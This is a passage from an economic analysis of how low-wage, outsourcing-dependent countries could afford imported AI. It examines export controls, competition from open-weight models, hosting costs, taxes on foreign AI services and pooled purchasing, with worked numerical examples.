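Electricity can attract data centres, but selling it is a poor substitute for exporting labour. At $50 per megawatt-hour, a country would have to supply 92 gigawatts around the clock, the output of about 90 large nuclear reactors, to earn the $40.3 billion that Philippine outsourcing brought in last year. The country's bargaining position is also weaker before construction, when the company can still choose another site. Once the data centre is built, the company cannot move it, so the government can raise taxes, although this may deter the next investor.

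A large home market is probably the most useful of the three. India, for example, is Claude's second-largest market by number of conversations. Serving one more customer costs little compared with building the model, so a developer would rather accept a low price than lose a country of that size. India could use this to ask for discounts, local hosting or better support for its languages. But its leverage also depends on how much its people spend, since 100 million customers paying $2 a month bring in the same revenue as 10 million paying $20. Rwanda, with a small population and low wages, could not bargain this way on its own.

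### American and Chinese export controls

Even a country with cheap power and a large market needs chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, introduced a chip rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. The government says it is concerned that companies there could pass the chips on to China.

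The rule makes it easier for Brazil to host AI computing than to own it, because it exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States from the licence requirement. A Brazilian company that wants its own data centre has to wait for its supplier to get a licence, while a qualifying American company could build one in Brazil without that step, as long as the exporter reports the sale.

The rule also covers remote use, which BIS (2026) says is meant to stop companies from getting round the controls by renting computing in third countries. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rates about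 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. A Malaysian data centre with Chinese clients could reach that quickly.

The same rule formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up worldwide licensing for chips and controlled the export of some models. But the government has restricted models in other ways. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Chow 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic responded by turning both models off for every customer, three days after releasing them. Its older models stayed available, and by September a newer version, Fable 5.1, was on general release.

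The CNBC story *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approves private releases. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework for such decisions was still unpublished in October, and notes that it may or may not prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A government planning to run its tax office on an American model therefore can't look up the conditions under which it might lose access.

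Still, withholding AI is expensive for the country that does it. If the United States does so, American companies lose sales and their customers have a reason to try Chinese models. Washington is also trying to sell more AI abroad through its American AI Exports Program. Boston Global Forum's *CNAS Insight* (2026) summarises an argument that the programme will succeed only if it offers buyers more control over the AI they use. Buyers can use competition between American and Chinese suppliers to bargain for that control. Delayed access to the newest models is also more likely than a complete cut-off, and would do less harm to a call centre that answers routine questions with last year's model.

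China is tightening its own controls. In October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce published *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports but exempt technology that is already public. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict exports of models with more than two trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but would automatically license future open releases. Using a Chinese model over the internet would need no licence, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A few days later, an account linked to China's state broadcaster said that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). China therefore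 seems to want foreigners to keep using its models, while keeping the power to restrict access later.

### How open-weight models limit prices

A model's weights are its learned parameters. If a developer publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, and companies can compete to host it. A customer then has little reason to pay a closed supplier much more than the cost of running the open model:

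highest price for a closed model = cost of using the best open model + extra value of the closed one

In the earlier bargaining example, a supplier whose own cost was $20 charged $60 for a task because local staff cost $100. If an open model could do the task equally well for $30, the same even split of the saving would bring the price down to $25.

This works only if open models are nearly as good as closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by looking up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's test score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but the gap grows each day until someone releases a better open model. Raschka also notes that developers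 may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a similar lag, with open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of software tasks they can complete. In September the best open model scored three points below the closed leader and cost 60% as much. Closed suppliers therefore face strong competition for work that models have been able to do for a year, such as answering simple customer questions, but can charge much more for work that only became possible last month.

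Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that recent Chinese models can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. They describe a fear that customers will start treating models as interchangeable, which would be disastrous for leading developers' profit margins. That change would benefit countries that import AI.

American companies already use Chinese open models to save money. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) spent seven months investigating Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Their joint report, published in November, found that companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading models, and that no American open model was competitive at the price customers wanted. According to *US companies’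 use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the companies used Chinese models for customer support, coding and taking inventory.

The committees also give reasons to doubt that the low prices will last. Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and rely on state funds and subsidised computing. New licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The committees accuse major Chinese developers of using fake accounts to copy the abilities of American models. If such copying is an important reason open models are so close behind, better protection of American models would widen the gap and give closed suppliers more pricing power.

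The chairmen have a security case, and they compare Chinese AI to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress set aside $5 billion to remove. The comparison is stronger on security than on price, because a company can keep running model weights it has already downloaded, whatever the developer charges for the next version. But the political dispute could affect outsourcing countries. If American clients decided to avoid Chinese models, a call centre in Manila that served them would have to pay for a more expensive model.

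Cheap open models also do not help everyone in a poor country. The competition they create saves a clinic in Manila money, but it also makes it cheaper for foreign customers to replace outsourced staff, which pushes down call-centre agents' pay.

### What it costs to run a free model

Downloading a model costs almost nothing, but running it takes chips, electricity and engineers. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog post about the House report, says that Airbnb uses adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, partly for an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. Airbnb had paid no Chinese developer for the models, but running them on the machines of service providers in the United States costs money.

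The bill depends on how much work there is. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. If each takes one byte, the weights fill 1,100 gigabytes and need 14 80-gigabyte H100 chips. An operator would probably use two eight-chip servers, to leave room for customers' data. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the two servers cost $768 a day. That is as much as 55 average employees earn in a day in the Philippines, but less than three earn in the United States.

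The chips would cost about 8 cents a task at 10,000 tasks a day, but $7.68 a task at 100 a day. Most small firms would therefore do better to buy from a hosting company that serves many customers. theCUBE Research points out that a firm without the skills to run a model has to hire someone else to do it, and so gives up some of the control that open weights offered. The hosting company may well be abroad. If so, the country still pays for AI in foreign currency, although it can choose between more suppliers.

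### How a tax on imported AI would work

When a firm replaces staff with foreign AI, its government can lose tax revenue. In the accounting firm from the earlier example, $60 of AI replaced $100 of wages and raised the owner's profit by $40. If the government taxes wages at 20% and profits at 25%, it loses $20 in wage tax and gains $10 in profit tax. It usually cannot tax the foreign supplier's profit, because most tax treaties allow this only if the supplier has an office or other fixed place of business in the country. If the staff had worked informally and paid no tax, the government would gain $10. The problem is therefore most serious for countries with many office workers on formal contracts.

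A government could charge value-added tax (VAT) on AI services, which foreign suppliers would collect from their customers. But businesses can usually reclaim VAT, so the tax would raise money mainly from individual subscribers and would rarely affect a firm's choice between AI and staff. A withholding tax would affect that choice. The firm would deduct, say, 10% from its payment to the supplier and send it to the government.

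Who ends up paying the tax depends on how much competition the supplier faces. The table adds a tax of $10 per task to the earlier bargaining example, where local staff cost $100 and the supplier's own cost is $20.

| Supplier's share of the saving | Price before the tax | Customer pays after the tax | Supplier receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $100 | $100 | $90 |
| Half | $60 | $65 | $55 |
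| None | $20 | $30 | $20 |

A supplier without competitors pays the whole tax, because it was already charging as much as the customer would accept. If competition has pushed the price down to cost, the customer pays the whole tax. The tax therefore works best where AI is overpriced, and open models make overpricing less common. Experience with other digital services suggests that customers often pay. After Britain introduced a 2% tax on large digital companies in 2020, Google added 2% to the price of advertisements shown there.

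A tax on AI would hurt exporters most. In the earlier example, an exporter whose staff reviewed AI output could do an hour's worth of work for $8, including $6 for AI. A 25% tax on the AI would raise the cost to $9.50, and customers could go to an untaxed competitor in another country for $8. The government could avoid this by refunding the tax on exports, as it does with VAT. A tax would also raise the price for people who use AI because they cannot afford a professional.

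The tax would protect jobs only briefly. If the price of AI fell 13-fold a year, a 25% tax would delay the point at which AI becomes cheaper than local workers by about a month. If the price halved each year, the delay would be about four months.

Trade rules limit how a government can design such a tax. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions and have extended this moratorium several times. The 2024 extension ran until the next ministerial conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first. Unless members extend it again, WTO rules no longer stop a country from charging these duties. But many countries have given up the right to charge them in other agreements. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact, prohibits its members, including Vietnam, Malaysia, Mexico and Peru, from doing so.

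The moratorium covers only customs duties, so governments can charge VAT on AI whether or not the moratorium is in force. A tax on foreign suppliers alone is riskier, because the WTO's services agreement bars discrimination in any sector where a country has promised equal treatment. Suppliers' governments may also retaliate, even if the tax is legal. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after the United States broke off trade talks over it, and most low-wage countries would find such pressure harder to resist.

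### Hosting, pooled purchasing and new exports

Instead of taxing foreign AI, a country could run its own data centres. This would keep sensitive records in the country and protect users if a foreign company closed their accounts. But the country would have to import the chips, so it would still spend foreign currency on AI, only earlier. The chips would also lose value quickly. If the cost of computing halved each year, a data centre that opened today would compete two years later with new ones that cost a quarter as much for the same capacity. Hosting makes most sense where power is cheap and reliable. Elsewhere, as Björkegren notes, people can use data centres in other countries.

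Countries could also buy AI together, as many already do with vaccines. A group of 20 governments could share the cost of adapting a model to regional languages, and would be more likely to get a discount than any of them alone. The main danger is a long contract at a fixed price. Suppose the group gets 20% off for three years on a service that costs $1 million a year, and the market price halves each year. It would pay $2.4 million in total, compared with $1.75 million at market prices. A contract linked to the market price, with the right to switch supplier, would avoid this overpayment. Björkegren also recommends having several suppliers of both models and data centres, to keep prices down and make political disruption less likely.

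AI Frontiers suggests moving into work that needs local knowledge or physical presence, such as healthcare, education and tourism. Of these, only tourism brings in much foreign currency, because clinics and schools mostly serve residents. To replace a tenth of its outsourcing revenue, the Philippines would need about four million more visitors spending $1,000 each, on top of the just under six million who came in 2024. There are smaller opportunities in technology. Björkegren gives the example of Kenyan entrepreneurs who developed ways to run AI on the device itself because networks were unreliable. Customers elsewhere now want this too.

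Some governments are still counting on outsourcing. Kenya's national policy aims for a million BPO jobs in five years, according to AI Frontiers. That is an average of 200,000 a year, more than the much larger Philippine industry has added in any year since 2023. The target would be ambitious even without AI. Rwanda took a similar approach in 2013, when it began building internet infrastructure to attract foreign employers. That infrastructure will keep some of its value even if the employers don't come, because Rwandan firms can use it to buy AI.

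In Kigali in April 2025, African governments also backed a fund for AI on the continent. Its target is $60 billion in public, private and charitable money, or about $40 for each person in Africa. If the fund spends most of the money on chips straight away, its equipment will soon be out of date. Power lines, digital records and language data would last longer and be useful with any supplier's model.

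### Cheap expertise where experts are scarce

The best argument for optimism is that AI can do work in poor countries that nobody is doing now. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis. The model is small enough to run on the phone, so they need no signal, and no foreign company can cut them off or charge them for each question.

Paid AI services can also benefit a country when they don't replace local workers. Suppose a farmer would pay up to $2 for advice that an agronomist sells for $15, so she doesn't buy it. If an AI service charges 50 cents, she is $1.50 better off, even though the 50 cents goes abroad. No agronomist loses a customer, so her country, unlike the accounting firm's, has no lost wages to set against the gain.

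Björkegren argues that if AI becomes cheap enough, people will use it for problems that were never worth a professional's time. In Kenya, where 90% of people settle disputes outside the formal justice system, AI could help them reach agreements without a court. Björkegren also cites evidence that a university education raises pay slightly more in poorer countries than in rich ones, which suggests expertise is valuable there. But the evidence is indirect, because some graduates earn that pay by working for foreign customers or moving abroad.

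How much people gain also depends on what they can do with AI advice. A farmer who learns that her cassava is diseased still needs healthy plants to replace it, and a patient with the right diagnosis still needs the medicine. Schools and clinics may gain more where the main problem is a lack of knowledge, such as when a nurse has medicines but no doctor to ask.

Small benefits add up across a population. If the Philippines lost 100,000 call-centre jobs that each paid $5,000 a year, workers would lose $500 million a year. The country has about 115 million people, so cheap medical, legal and farming advice worth $4.35 a year to each of them would offset that loss in total. But most of the people who gained would not be the ones who lost their jobs, and the advice would not replace the foreign currency that the call centres earned.
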